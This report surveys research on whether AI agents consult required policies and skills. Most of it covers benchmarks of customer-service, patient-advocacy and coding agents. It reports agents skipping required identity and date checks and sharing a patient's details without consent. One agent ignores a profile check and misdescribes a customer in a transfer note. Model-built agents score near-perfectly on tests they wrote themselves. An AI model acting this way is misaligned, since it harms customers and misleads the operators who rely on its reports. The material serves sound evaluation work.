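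To find out why runs failed, Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failure from the task and the log, then grouped the explanations. They attributed about 23% of failures to inefficient search and unwarranted assumptions. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume the customer means a credit card, although the knowledge base describes referral programmes for other accounts. Another 14.5% of failures came from products and policies that affect one another. About 5% came from doing things in the wrong order, such as requesting a credit limit increase while a dispute was open, which the bank rejects automatically. About 4% came from trusting what the customer said.

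The 23% includes agents that searched a great deal but badly, so it is not a rate of under-consultation. Still, it is similar in size to the effect of supplying the documents, which removed about 18% of the failures. Averaged over all the models, supplying them raised the success rate from 16.9% with the same search tool to 32.2%.

Newer models do considerably better. In a May 2026 update announced by Barres (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, Sierra reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, up from 25.5% for the best model in March. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These models find the documents themselves, yet they outperform the best model of early 2026 when it was given the documents. Artificial Analysis gives success rates, costs and token counts but not document recall, so it is unclear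 how much of the gain comes from better searching and how much from better use of the documents they find.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks but had AI models build the banking agent. The best result was 24.3%, which is much lower than the success rates above but not comparable with them, because the score takes the lowest result from three separately built agents for each task.

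### What a recorded read leaves open

A logged access may not mean that the agent read the rule. Chen and colleagues counted text searches as accesses, but a search may return only one line of a policy. A stricter count would check whether the tool returned the passage with the relevant condition. *AtlasNav* does this in a separate stage, which compares what the agent saw with a fixed list of passages. Even a verified read shows that the agent had access to the guidance, not that it followed it, as *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) notes about skill files. The same limit applies to loaded-skill recall, which counts the skills an agent opened instead of the policies.

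The list of required rules can also be wrong. A minimal list contains only what an agent needs to reach the correct result, so it omits any rule that applied but didn't change the outcome. Ignoring such a rule would not lower an agent's count. If two documents contain the same rule and only one is on the list, an agent that read only the other appears to have skipped the rule.

It is risky to have the model that builds the agent also write the tests, though it may save the operator effort. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, 65% of builds scored nearly perfectly on tests the building model had written for itself, and these tests had a median of only 7.5 examples. In a closer look at builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the average gain was 16.9 points on the model's own tests but 3.2 on the independent test.

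Counting only exact matches with the listed rule can also undervalue what the agent did read. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained a small language model to decide whether an airline agent's next action should go ahead, be checked further or be refused. They tested it on 85 situations from 15 tasks, varying only the policy text it received. They scored it with macro-F1, which weights the three decisions equally and has a maximum of 1.

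| Policy text supplied | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The governing rule | 0.60 |
| The search tool's top result | 0.58 |
| A random other text | 0.32 |
| None | 0.21 |

The search tool ranked the governing rule first in only 7% of the situations, but its results helped the model almost as much as the governing rule did. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, running from 0.23 worse than the governing rule to 0.21 better, so the experiment doesn't show that the two are equally good. The gap also grew to about 0.15 when the researchers trained the model much less or much more.

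We can't conclude from this that any related policy will do. In 59 of the 79 situations where the top result was not the governing rule, an annotator judged it to be a rule that didn't apply. The retrieved texts were closer to the customer's request than random ones and about twice as long. The collection also included statements about particular bookings as well as general rules. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein think the model was picking up useful context about the case. A company handbook has no notes on the current customer's booking, so an agent that opens the wrong policy there may gain much less.

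Their search results also show that an exact-match score can change with the mix of cases. The governing rule was among the top five results in half of the situations where the agent should refuse, 5% of those where it should check further, and none of those where it should go ahead. An agent's recall could therefore fall just because more customers asked for things the policy allows.

Operators can check their own counts with the same comparison. They can stop a sample of runs just before a governed action and continue each one with the required rule, the text the agent had opened, an unrelated rule, or nothing. If the opened text leads to the same decisions as the required rule, the list may be too narrow. If the agent decides wrongly even with the required rule in front of it, getting it to open more documents won't solve the problem.

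## Correct outcomes reached without the required check

Suppose an airline lets customers cancel a booking for a refund within 24 hours of making it. A customer says they booked this morning and want to cancel. A careful agent checks the booking date before cancelling, while a careless one takes the customer's word. If the customer told the truth, both runs leave the database in the same state, so both get full marks on a test that scores only the final state. But the careless agent would also have cancelled for a customer who made the same claim and had actually booked last month.

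When Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench's scoring, they acknowledged that an agent could return an item without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires and still score full marks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives examples from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. Agents made three address updates in an order the policy forbids, and all three runs earned full marks because the database ended up correct.

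A live service has no correct final state to compare results with, so many operators have a language model judge the transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on airline and retail conversations. Human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database in 11 conversations. The main judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it received, and a stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A judge that misses forbidden changes will probably also miss a skipped check when the result is correct.

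### Replaying the policy against the log

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2026) presents a method for finding near-misses, which are runs that end correctly although the agent skipped a check the policy required. The method uses guard code, which is derived from the policy and normally checks an action before the agent carries it out. The researchers instead run this code on finished logs to learn which facts each action depended on.

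1. Find each call in the log that changed the database, such as the cancellation.
2. Run the guard code for that call with the same arguments. For a cancellation, the code fetches the booking and compares its date with the current time.
3. List the data the guard code reads. These are the facts the agent needed.
4. Search the earlier part of the log for any call that supplied those facts. A call that listed all the customer's bookings would also have shown the date. The customer's own statement doesn't count.
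5. If no call supplied a required fact and the run still ended correctly, record a near-miss.

The fourth step is the hardest, because an agent can often get the same fact in several ways. Rabinovich and colleagues tried both having a language model search each log directly and having it write a search program once, which people can then inspect and correct. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found near-misses in 7% of each agent's runs.

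The search programs written by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex both found every near-miss. Claude Sonnet 4's program raised no false alarms, but about 60% of the alarms from GPT-5.1-Codex's program were false because it often missed a call that had supplied the fact. GPT-5.1-Codex's program would have put the near-miss rates at 17% and 20%. The results of direct searches by the two models fell in between.

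The perfect score is based on only about 28 near-misses, and the researchers chose the best of four detectors using the same labels. An operator who copies the method should label a sample of its own runs by hand, because a poor search program can more than double the apparent rate.

### Near-misses in the airline tasks

Rabinovich and colleagues ran each of six models four times on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, for 200 runs per model. Near-misses made up 8 to 17% of the runs that changed the database. The counts of correct runs and near-misses below follow from the published rates.

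| Model | Runs that changed the database | Correct runs | Near-misses | Share of runs with a change | Share of correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 104 | 17 | 17% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 146 | 14 | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 154 | 12 | 14% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 119 | 14 | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 120 | 8 | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 78 | 12 | 8% | 15% |

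The published near-miss rate includes failed runs in its denominator, although a failed run cannot be a near-miss. This makes Qwen2.5-72b look better than it should, because it changed the database in 144 runs but completed only 78 tasks correctly. Its published rate is the lowest of any model, but its rate is the second highest when only correct runs are counted. Each model had so few near-misses that chance could explain much of the difference between models.

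GPT-5-chat had the most near-misses but the fewest outright policy violations, which occurred in 12% of its runs. A low violation rate therefore doesn't show that an agent checks carefully.

Agents skipped checks most often when they changed the flights on a booking. The policy allows a change only to a flight whose status is "available", and agents often changed flights without making any call that showed the status. The tool for checking a flight's status was one of two the researchers added because the benchmark lacked them. Agents also used the payment method recorded on the original booking without opening the customer's profile to confirm that it was still valid.

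As in the original τ-bench, the airline policy was in the system prompt, so agents did not need to look it up. In these near-misses, they failed to check facts, so the 8 to 17% is not an estimate of how often agents fail to look up a rule they need.

### Adapting the method to missed rule lookups

The same method could detect missed rule lookups if developers stored, with each piece of guard code, a reference to the policy passage it came from. The replay would then list the rules the agent needed as well as the facts. The detector would search the log to check whether each rule appeared in a tool result before the agent acted.

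Suppose a customer returns headphones after 10 days to a shop that accepts electronics returns within 14 days. The agent retrieves the purchase date and pays the refund without opening the returns policy. The IBM method does not flag the refund, because the agent read the date. The adapted version records a near-miss, because the log did not contain the 14-day limit.

The detector, like a count of policy-read recall, has to accept every document that contains the rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an automatic check that was too narrow. It required verification before a destructive action but accepted only one method, so it raised an alarm when an agent had verified another way. For rules that code cannot test, the operator has to list the governing passage by hand.

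*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) provides a suitable test setting. It compares two harnesses on the original τ-bench airline tasks, one that puts the policy in the system prompt and one that puts it in a file the agent must open. Running both detectors on such logs would separate missed lookups from missed fact checks. However, the benchmark scores a run only when the conversation ends in an expected way, so it graded 98% of the runs with the policy in the prompt but only 51% of the runs with the policy in a file. The researcher would have to grade the remaining runs first, or the count would omit near-misses among them.

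### Broader counts of broken procedure

Other benchmarks count many more kinds of fault in how agents reach a correct outcome. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents as patient advocates, who help patients get care that a clinician has recommended. An advocate might find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription for it and order the walker from a supplier. The benchmark has 47 simulated cases, called worlds, based on real cases that expert advocates reviewed.

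The agent starts with a brief and a few contacts, and has up to 150 actions to find the remaining information and complete the work. A language model translates the agent's requests into operations, but an ordinary program stores the facts and determines what each operation does. At every action, the program checks whether the agent has permission, whether its facts come from a confirmed source, and whether the case prohibits the action. No language model judges the result, though a mistranslated request could affect it.

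Fourteen models attempted each world three times, for 1,974 runs. They reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but in 254 of these (28%) they broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission, in 126 it acted or sent a message without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it took a prohibited action. Some runs had more than one fault. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14% of the runs where it reached the outcomes.

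Many of these runs are worse than near-misses. In one, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact only the primary care office. The agent then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number. The harm had already occurred, but the list of required outcomes didn't cover it. The 126 runs with missing evidence, 14% of those that reached the required outcomes, are the closest match to the IBM near-misses. Agents opened the playbook on consent in most runs, so the 28% doesn't measure how often they failed to look up the rule.

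Vasudevan and colleagues also cite a finding that 27 to 78% of successes in τ-bench hide procedural violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reported this after testing three models on the airline and retail tasks. The range runs from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks. GPT-5 was also the judge, and it flagged a success if the agent acted against the policy, misstated the policy, misreported data, gave a false account of its actions, ignored the user's wishes or left a question unanswered.

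Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline runs, confirmed 124 of them, and recorded actions against the policy in 50. Such runs made up about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 29% of Mistral-Large-3's. A skipped check is only one kind of action against the policy, so the share of successes with a skipped check cannot exceed these figures.

In one of the flagged runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent checked the profile, which listed a regular membership, but ignored the result. It transferred the customer to a human colleague and described them as a "Gold member" in the transfer note.

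Rates can be even higher when the list of rules is longer. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found a violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored full marks. The model's most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. They also recorded seven instances of a far more serious violation, in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check.

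*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries. Of the 582 runs that reached the correct outcome, 466 (80%) failed the checks on procedure. An agent could fail, for example, by not telling a bank customer that they must confirm a reported error in writing. In one set of runs, removing the checks on how the agent submitted the final request raised the share that passed on both outcome and procedure from 0.8% to 18.3%. Operators should therefore report required checks that an agent missed separately from other procedural faults.

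### What near-misses cost when customers lie

An agent that cancels a booking without reading its date would also have cancelled for a customer who sent the same messages but lied about the date, unless the tool's own code refused. Near-misses like this can therefore be used to estimate future losses.

Suppose the agent acts on an unchecked claim in a share s of requests, and a share q of those claims are false. If L is, as before, the loss from a wrong action, the expected loss per request is s·q·L.

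Suppose a shop receives 10,000 refund claims a month and its agent skips the date check in 12% of them, close to the average across the IBM runs that changed the database. If every customer is honest, the shop has 1,200 near-misses and loses nothing. If 2% of those 1,200 claims are false, it pays 24 wrong refunds at $60 each, or $1,440. The 1,200 skipped checks would have cost $60 at five cents each. The checks are worthwhile if more than one claim in 1,200 is false.

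In this example, dishonesty lowers the near-miss count from 1,200 to 1,176 because 24 of the skipped checks now lead to violations. The agent hasn't become more careful, so an operator should run the detector on failed runs as well and count all the skipped checks.

The 12% is only a rough guide to the risk from liars, because it includes checks on flight status, where the customer's honesty makes no difference. Liars can also look for weak points. If an agent skips the check 12% of the time at random and a refusal has no consequences, a customer who tries five times has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. Some claims may work almost every time. Rabinovich and colleagues report that virtually all agents skipped the membership check when a clinic patient gave a customer number and claimed to be a Gold member. If the shop's agent skipped every date check, the monthly loss would be $12,000.

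An agent that skips the rule lookup can lose the shop money even when the customer is honest. If the shop shortens its return period for electronics from 14 days to seven, an agent that refunds ten-day-old headphones from habit will be wrong every time from the day the change takes effect. Earlier tests of the final state would not have revealed the problem, because the refunds were correct under the old rule.

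*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests agents against dishonest callers in the fictional bank from τ-Knowledge. Its 107 attacks include taking over other people's accounts, making false disputes and moving money for criminals. Four models handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attacks safely.

However, FraudBench doesn't measure how near-misses turn into losses. Every caller is an attacker, with no matching honest customers, and the results don't show which checks the agents skipped. Some attacks, such as a scam that persuades a genuine customer to send money, could also succeed against an agent that checks identity. The reported results come from one attempt per task, and a language model graded the transcripts without checking the database.

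One comparison in FraudBench is closer to rule lookup. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the attacks safely when the search tool supplied the relevant policy documents, but 51.0% when it had to find them among 698 documents. Pai and Xian attribute the drop to poor retrieval. That is plausible, but only 21 of the 107 tasks list their governing documents, so it is unclear what the search tool supplied for the other 86.

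A paired test would directly measure how much of the agent's success without the required check was luck. The researcher keeps the customer's messages the same, moves the booking date back three days in the database and runs the task again. To test a rule lookup, the researcher changes the limit in the policy document instead. The result is the share of near-misses, where the agent first acted correctly without checking, that end in a wrong action on the second run.

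### Whether a harmless skipped check is efficient

If a check would not have changed the result, skipping it saved time and money. Sharma and colleagues discuss this objection using an agent that was told to use a calculator tool but did simple sums in its reply instead. When the sum is right, the shortcut can look desirable. Under the value-of-information rule, skipping a check can also be the better choice, for example when the check would delay a $1 courtesy credit.

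Whether skipping the check was a good decision depends on what the agent had reason to believe before it acted, not on whether the result was correct. To justify skipping the date check on a $60 refund, the agent would need good evidence that fewer than one customer in 1,200 gives a false date. A single conversation can't provide that evidence, but the operator's records might.

There is also some evidence that agents don't break procedure to save effort. In BABA-Bench, runs that reached every outcome but broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that followed the procedure. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model in the same world, the rule-breaking run was six steps longer on average and was shorter in only a third of the 75 pairs. Longer runs give an agent more chances to break a rule, so the difference in length doesn't show that following procedure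 saves work.

The objection is weakest when the customer is owed the step itself, whatever the outcome. An agent that shares a patient's records without asking takes that decision away from the patient, even if the patient would have agreed.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that written policies should separate mandatory rules from optional guidance. An operator could then estimate the expected loss from skipping each mandatory check and rank near-misses by that loss. A skipped identity check before a large transfer would rank near the top, and a correct sum done without the calculator near the bottom.

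## Testing what keeps an agent from opening an available rule

A run log shows whether an agent opened a rule before acting, but not why it left one unopened. The agent may have missed the rule's description among hundreds of others, or it may have been focused on the task. Some models also rarely open files unless told to. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a tester can tell the causes apart by rerunning the task with one condition changed.

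### The same task with the rule missing, supplied and available

A tester can use the case of the customer who returns headphones after three weeks to a shop that allows 14 days, not the usual 30. The tester runs the conversation in three versions. In the first, the agent has no access to the policy, so the tester sees what it does by habit. In the second, the prompt contains the policy's full text. In the third, the policy is in a file, and the agent sees only the file's name and description. The customer's messages and the tools are the same in all three, and the request never mentions a policy.

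*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for skills. Agents would work with no skill, with the right skills chosen by a person, or with a whole library to choose from. The difference between the last two is what agents lose by having to find the skill themselves. The team has published the design but no results. When a person chooses the skills, the agent still has to open them, and agents leave some skills unopened even when they have no others to choose from. In that condition, a test of rules should instead put the text straight into the prompt.

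The log of the third version adds a useful check. Let a be the success rate with the rule supplied, b the rate without it, and r the share of runs in which the agent opened the available rule before acting. If failing to open the rule is the only problem, the success rate in the third version should be about

r·a + (1 − r)·b.

With a at 90%, b at 5% and r at 60%, the expected success rate is 56%. If the agent does succeed in 56% of runs, missed lookups explain the whole shortfall from 90%. If it succeeds in only 40%, something also goes wrong after it opens the file, or it opens the file mostly in the easier runs. A tester who hasn't measured r might blame the document. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) likewise warns that a failed run may mean only that the agent misjudged when a skill applied.

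Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested agents on programming features too new to be in the models' training data. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agents passed 53% of the tests both without documentation and with it installed as a skill. In 56% of cases, they never opened the skill. With a standing instruction to explore the project and then open the skill, they opened it more than 95% of the time and passed 79% of the tests.

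The formula predicts a pass rate of about 64% for the uninstructed agents, 11 points higher than their actual rate. However, the published pass rates are consistent with a suite of only 19 tests, so the gap amounts to about two tests and may be chance. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Agents bluntly ordered to open the skill tended to copy patterns from the documentation and overlook the project's own files.

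### Rules that contradict habit, and tasks with no rule

The local rule in the test has to contradict what the agent would do without reading it. Otherwise, an agent that never opens the policy gets the right result by luck. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) alters company handbooks so that an agent relying on a remembered policy fails.

If every local rule is stricter than usual, though, an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure will pass without reading anything. So the tester also needs some rules that are more lenient than usual, and some tasks that no rule covers.

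| Test case | Result from habit | Correct result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after three weeks, 14-day limit | Refund | Refusal | A missed lookup causes a wrong refund |
| Return after five weeks, 60-day limit | Refusal | Refund | Caution alone is not enough |
| Return after ten days, 14-day limit | Refund | Refund | A missed lookup appears only in the log |
| Customer asks for an order number | Answer | Answer | Any rule lookup is over-consultation |

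The version with the policy in the prompt can also reveal unnecessary lookups. If the tester leaves the policy file available, an agent that opens it is looking up text it already has.

*TriggerBench* (2026) shows why the control tasks matter. It tests whether language models bring up something relevant at the right moment unprompted, and pairs each scenario with one where they should stay silent. Strong reasoning models noticed more of the relevant moments, but some tended to give a reminder every time, and a test without controls would give such a model a perfect score.

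### How many runs a test needs

The same agent can open a rule in one run and skip it in the next, so a single run reveals little. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for studying this variation through 20,400 runs of coding agents in four harnesses with two models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the standard setup, the agent has one relevant skill and three others. As of early December 2026, the team had not published any results.

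Each task must first pass a check in Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, where the agent has to open the relevant skill in 60 runs out of 60. The check uses 60 runs because 59 without a miss are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent opens the skill more than 95% of the time. An agent that opens it exactly 95% of the time would do so n times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58.4.

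A single miss raises the requirement to 93 runs. Showing a rate above 99% takes 299 runs without a miss, while ten runs without a miss only show that the rate is above 74%.

Many tasks need several rules. If an agent makes each of four independent lookups 60% of the time, it makes all four in only 13% of runs (0.6⁴). To make all four in 95% of runs, it would have to make each one about 98.7% of the time. Real lookups are unlikely to be independent, since one policy often refers to another. An operator should therefore count the runs in which the agent makes every lookup the task needs.

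Comparing two conditions also takes many runs. Lee and colleagues plan ten runs for most conditions, and two groups of ten differ significantly only if their rates are at least 40 percentage points apart. An 80% chance of detecting a 25-point change from a rate of 50% would require about 60 runs per condition. In their pilot, a typical run cost 5 to 15 cents depending on the harness and model, so 60 runs would cost roughly $3 to $9.

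An operator can use other parts of the protocol. If the agent already opens a skill every time, the test can't show an improvement, so some comparisons use the description that led agents to open the skill closest to half the time. The researchers will also test increasingly strong instructions to use skills, from "Use skills where relevant" to an order naming the skill. They will repeat each test with the relevant skill removed, to find out whether stronger wording makes agents open irrelevant ones.

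Repeating one task can't show how the agent handles others. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) ran 30 tasks five times per condition and used the task, not the run, as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Sixty runs of the same refund task would likewise count as one task, however precisely they measured the agent's behaviour on it.

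### Adding 1,000 irrelevant skills

Liu and colleagues' experiments on skill libraries provide the fullest evidence on why agents leave files unopened. The experiments used 82 tasks from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that supplies each task with the skills it needs and a program that checks the result. The tasks include filling in a court form, finding fraudulent invoices and programming a car's cruise control.

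The researchers always installed the skills each task needed and added 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted each task three times at each library size. The prompt required them to check for a matching skill before running commands. In a separate test, the same models received the task and the full list of skills but only had to pick the ones the task needed.

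| Irrelevant skills | Needed skills opened | Runs that opened none | Needed skills picked when picking was the only job | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 91.5% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 88.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 38.6% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills, more than half of the runs opened no skill, but the same models could pick out about three quarters of the needed ones. The gap was widest for GLM-5, which opened 20.9% and picked 82.5%.

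At the largest size, only about 7% of runs opened any skill that the task didn't need, so the agents were not opening the wrong skills instead. Recall also dropped in simple cases, from 91.9% to 38.0% on tasks that needed a single skill.

Three proprietary models showed the same decline in a smaller check on 37 tasks. Recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. The labs have since released stronger models, which may do better.

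Task success fell much less than recall, so an operator watching only the success rate would have noticed almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64.9% of its tasks with no irrelevant skills and 62.2% with 1,000, although with 1,000 it opened fewer than a third of the skills it needed.

The smaller fall is partly due to measuring from zero rather than from the score without skills. With no skills installed, the three open-weight models solved 29.2% of the tasks on average, so the skills added 22.4 points at first and only 9.4 points once the library contained 1,000 irrelevant ones. The agents lost 58% of the benefit, close to the 63% drop in recall.

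For a rule that contradicts habit, an agent rarely succeeds without the text, so missed lookups should lower the success rate more visibly.

### Hiding the competing descriptions

To look for the cause, Liu and colleagues took ten of the tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills and replaced parts of the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of similar length. They left the needed skills readable.

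| What the agent saw | Needed skills opened |
|---|---|
| No irrelevant skills | 73.5% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills, fully readable | 18.6% |
| Their names hidden | 43.7% |
| Their file locations hidden | 47.5% |
| Their names and locations hidden | 51.7% |
| Their descriptions hidden | 63.3% |
| All three hidden | 63.9% |

The list stayed about as long when the researchers hid the entries, so length alone can't explain most of the drop. Hiding only the descriptions helped about as much as hiding everything, so the descriptions seem to matter most. The researchers tested each field in 30 runs, one for each combination of task and model, so small differences between fields mean little.

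The researchers suggest that each description acts like a conditional instruction to open a skill if a particular situation arises. An agent working on a task must then keep track of a thousand such conditions, while a model that only has to pick skills can compare the descriptions with the task.

In the masking test, hiding the irrelevant descriptions also makes the needed skills easier to spot, because only their descriptions are still readable. The agent may have opened more skills for that reason, or because it had less to distract it. Replacing the irrelevant descriptions with readable but unhelpful text, such as product listings, would help separate the two explanations.

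Another experiment gives clearer evidence that having to do the task makes agents worse at identifying the skills they need. The researchers told agents to plan which skills they would use before starting work. This raised recall from 18.6% to 44.6%, still far below the level without irrelevant skills. In their first reply, the agents named 39.9% of the needed skills, compared with 70.6% for the same models on the same ten tasks when naming skills was all they had to do.

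Both groups saw nearly the same information and only had to name the skills at that point, but one group also had to begin the task. Agents did not always follow a correct plan. In one run, GLM-5 planned to open three skills for the cruise-control task, but it opened only the first and failed the task.

### From know-how to binding rules

These experiments tested skills, which are mostly know-how. *SkillsBench* defines them as how-to guidance, workflows, standard operating procedures and domain conventions. We can only infer that agents treat binding rules the same way.

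An agent that already knows how to do a task has a reason to skip a skill that explains it, but not a rule that governs it. If agents recognise this difference, they will open rules more often than skills. But they may instead open rules less often, because a difficult task prompts an agent to look for help and an easy but forbidden action does not. The healthcare runs in χ-Bench show that agents leave required policies unopened, but not whether they do so for the same reasons that they skip skills.

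The libraries also differ. Liu and colleagues drew their irrelevant skills at random from a marketplace, whereas a firm's policies resemble one another and may be harder to tell apart. Most software projects also have far fewer skills than the 1,000 in the largest test. Lee and colleagues use four skills as their standard case and treat 140 as an extreme. The bank's 698 documents and the healthcare handbook's 1,290 are closer in number to the largest test, but agents reach them through a search tool or a table of contents rather than a single long list.

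### Whether a task crowds out reading

Agents in a different setting also read less when they had a specific task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four simulated public services: a city budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each was a folder of records, procedures and schedules. Ten models worked in these folders for 2,400 runs.

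Three of the four prompts, such as "Do what you want," gave the agent no task. The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Agents read the domain files in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but in only 50.0% of the summary runs. They produced a document or set themselves a task in 18.7% of the open-ended runs and 86.0% of the summary runs. In at least 36% of the summary runs, therefore, the agent did one or the other without reading any domain files.

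This fits the idea that a task draws attention away from reading, but other explanations are plausible. An agent with no task had up to 50 steps and little else to do, while one with a task could write a file and stop. A list of file names might also pass as a summary of the directory. The domain files included records as well as procedures, so the figures don't measure rule lookup alone. Most of the models were small or old.

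A fifth prompt told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, and 90% of those runs read a domain file. This general request for work hardly reduced reading, so the drop seems to come from asking for a specific product. To test whether the same is true of rules, a researcher could set a task that requires a procedure and count only what the agent reads before it first changes the records.

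The study also ranked the models by how often they read files in a nearly empty folder, and this ranking correlated only weakly (0.19) with their ranking in the public-service folders. The comparison is rough because the nearly empty folder had only two files to count. Even so, an operator should test the agent on a copy of the documents it will use.

Studies of prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right moment) better isolate the effect of a competing task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), which tested three models on over 8,000 prompts, reports that models followed formatting instructions 2 to 21% less often when they also had to solve a problem. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the answer and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something.

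Formatting is much simpler than deciding to consult a policy. But the difference suggests an easy experiment for an operator, comparing the instruction "open the policy before paying a refund" with "never pay a refund until you have opened the policy".

*TriggerBench* compares remembering on request with remembering unprompted. In contexts of up to 100,000 tokens, leading models recalled information about 98% of the time when asked, but their ability to bring it up unprompted clearly declined. An agent that can find the returns policy when asked may therefore still fail to think of it when a customer wants a refund.

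### Differences between models

Models varied most in a computer security study. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They collected 83 auditing skills and ran 40 audits, with and without them installed, using seven combinations of harness and model. They did not tell the agents to use the skills. The contracts contained 120 known flaws.

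| Harness and model | Audits in which the agent opened a skill | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 62 | 64 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 32 | 29 |

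GPT-5.5 opened at least one skill in every audit, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none in the same harness with the same skills available, so the difference came from the model. Gao and colleagues conclude that whether an agent opens a skill depends mainly on the model's capability and little on the harness.

The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than the contrast suggests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only model tested in several harnesses, and it opened almost no skills in any of them, so the test could hardly have revealed a harness that discourages lookups. As for capability, Claude Opus 4.8 found more flaws without skills than any model except GPT-5.5, yet it opened none when they were available. A strong model may skip skills because it can do most of the work without them.

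When agents never opened a skill, their totals still changed by two or three flaws, so changes of that size are probably chance. GPT-5.5's gain of 18 is much larger, and it gained 16 and 22 in two further pairs of runs.

A zero in all 40 audits could also mean that the harness didn't find the skills or that the log didn't record the agent opening them. A tester can check by adding a run whose prompt names a skill and includes a request to open it. The lack of an instruction to check for skills may also matter. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.6, opened most of the needed skills when no irrelevant ones were present, but its prompt included an instruction to check. When Vercel added an instruction, agents went from opening the skill in fewer than half of cases to opening it in almost all of them.

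### Weighing the causes

Competing descriptions better explain why the problem grows with the library than why it exists at all. Even with no irrelevant skills, the models in the skill-loading study picked 98.4% of the needed skills but opened only 73.6%, so irrelevant skills could not have caused that gap of about 25 points.

When a model only had to pick the needed skills, adding 1,000 irrelevant ones lowered the share it picked by 24.5 percentage points. When an agent also had to do the task, adding them lowered the share it opened by 46.2 points. If the effects simply add up, about half of the fall in opening comes from the needed skills being harder to recognise, and the other half appears only when the agent also has to do the task.

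Attention to the task is a plausible reason for the gap that remains in small libraries, but judgement may also play a part. Unlike picking a skill, opening one takes a step and adds text to the context, so an agent may recognise a skill and decide to do without it. The planning experiment is better evidence for the role of attention because the agents only had to name the skills, and they still named far fewer when they also had to start work. But it covered only ten tasks, all with 1,000 irrelevant skills, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is with a short list.

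The differences between models are large enough to outweigh either effect. In the audits, one model opened skills every time and another never did, although both had the same 83 descriptions. This comparison doesn't identify the cause, which could be the models' training, their responses to the harness's instructions or their ability to work without help. An operator who switches models should therefore repeat the test, even if the rules and the harness stay the same.

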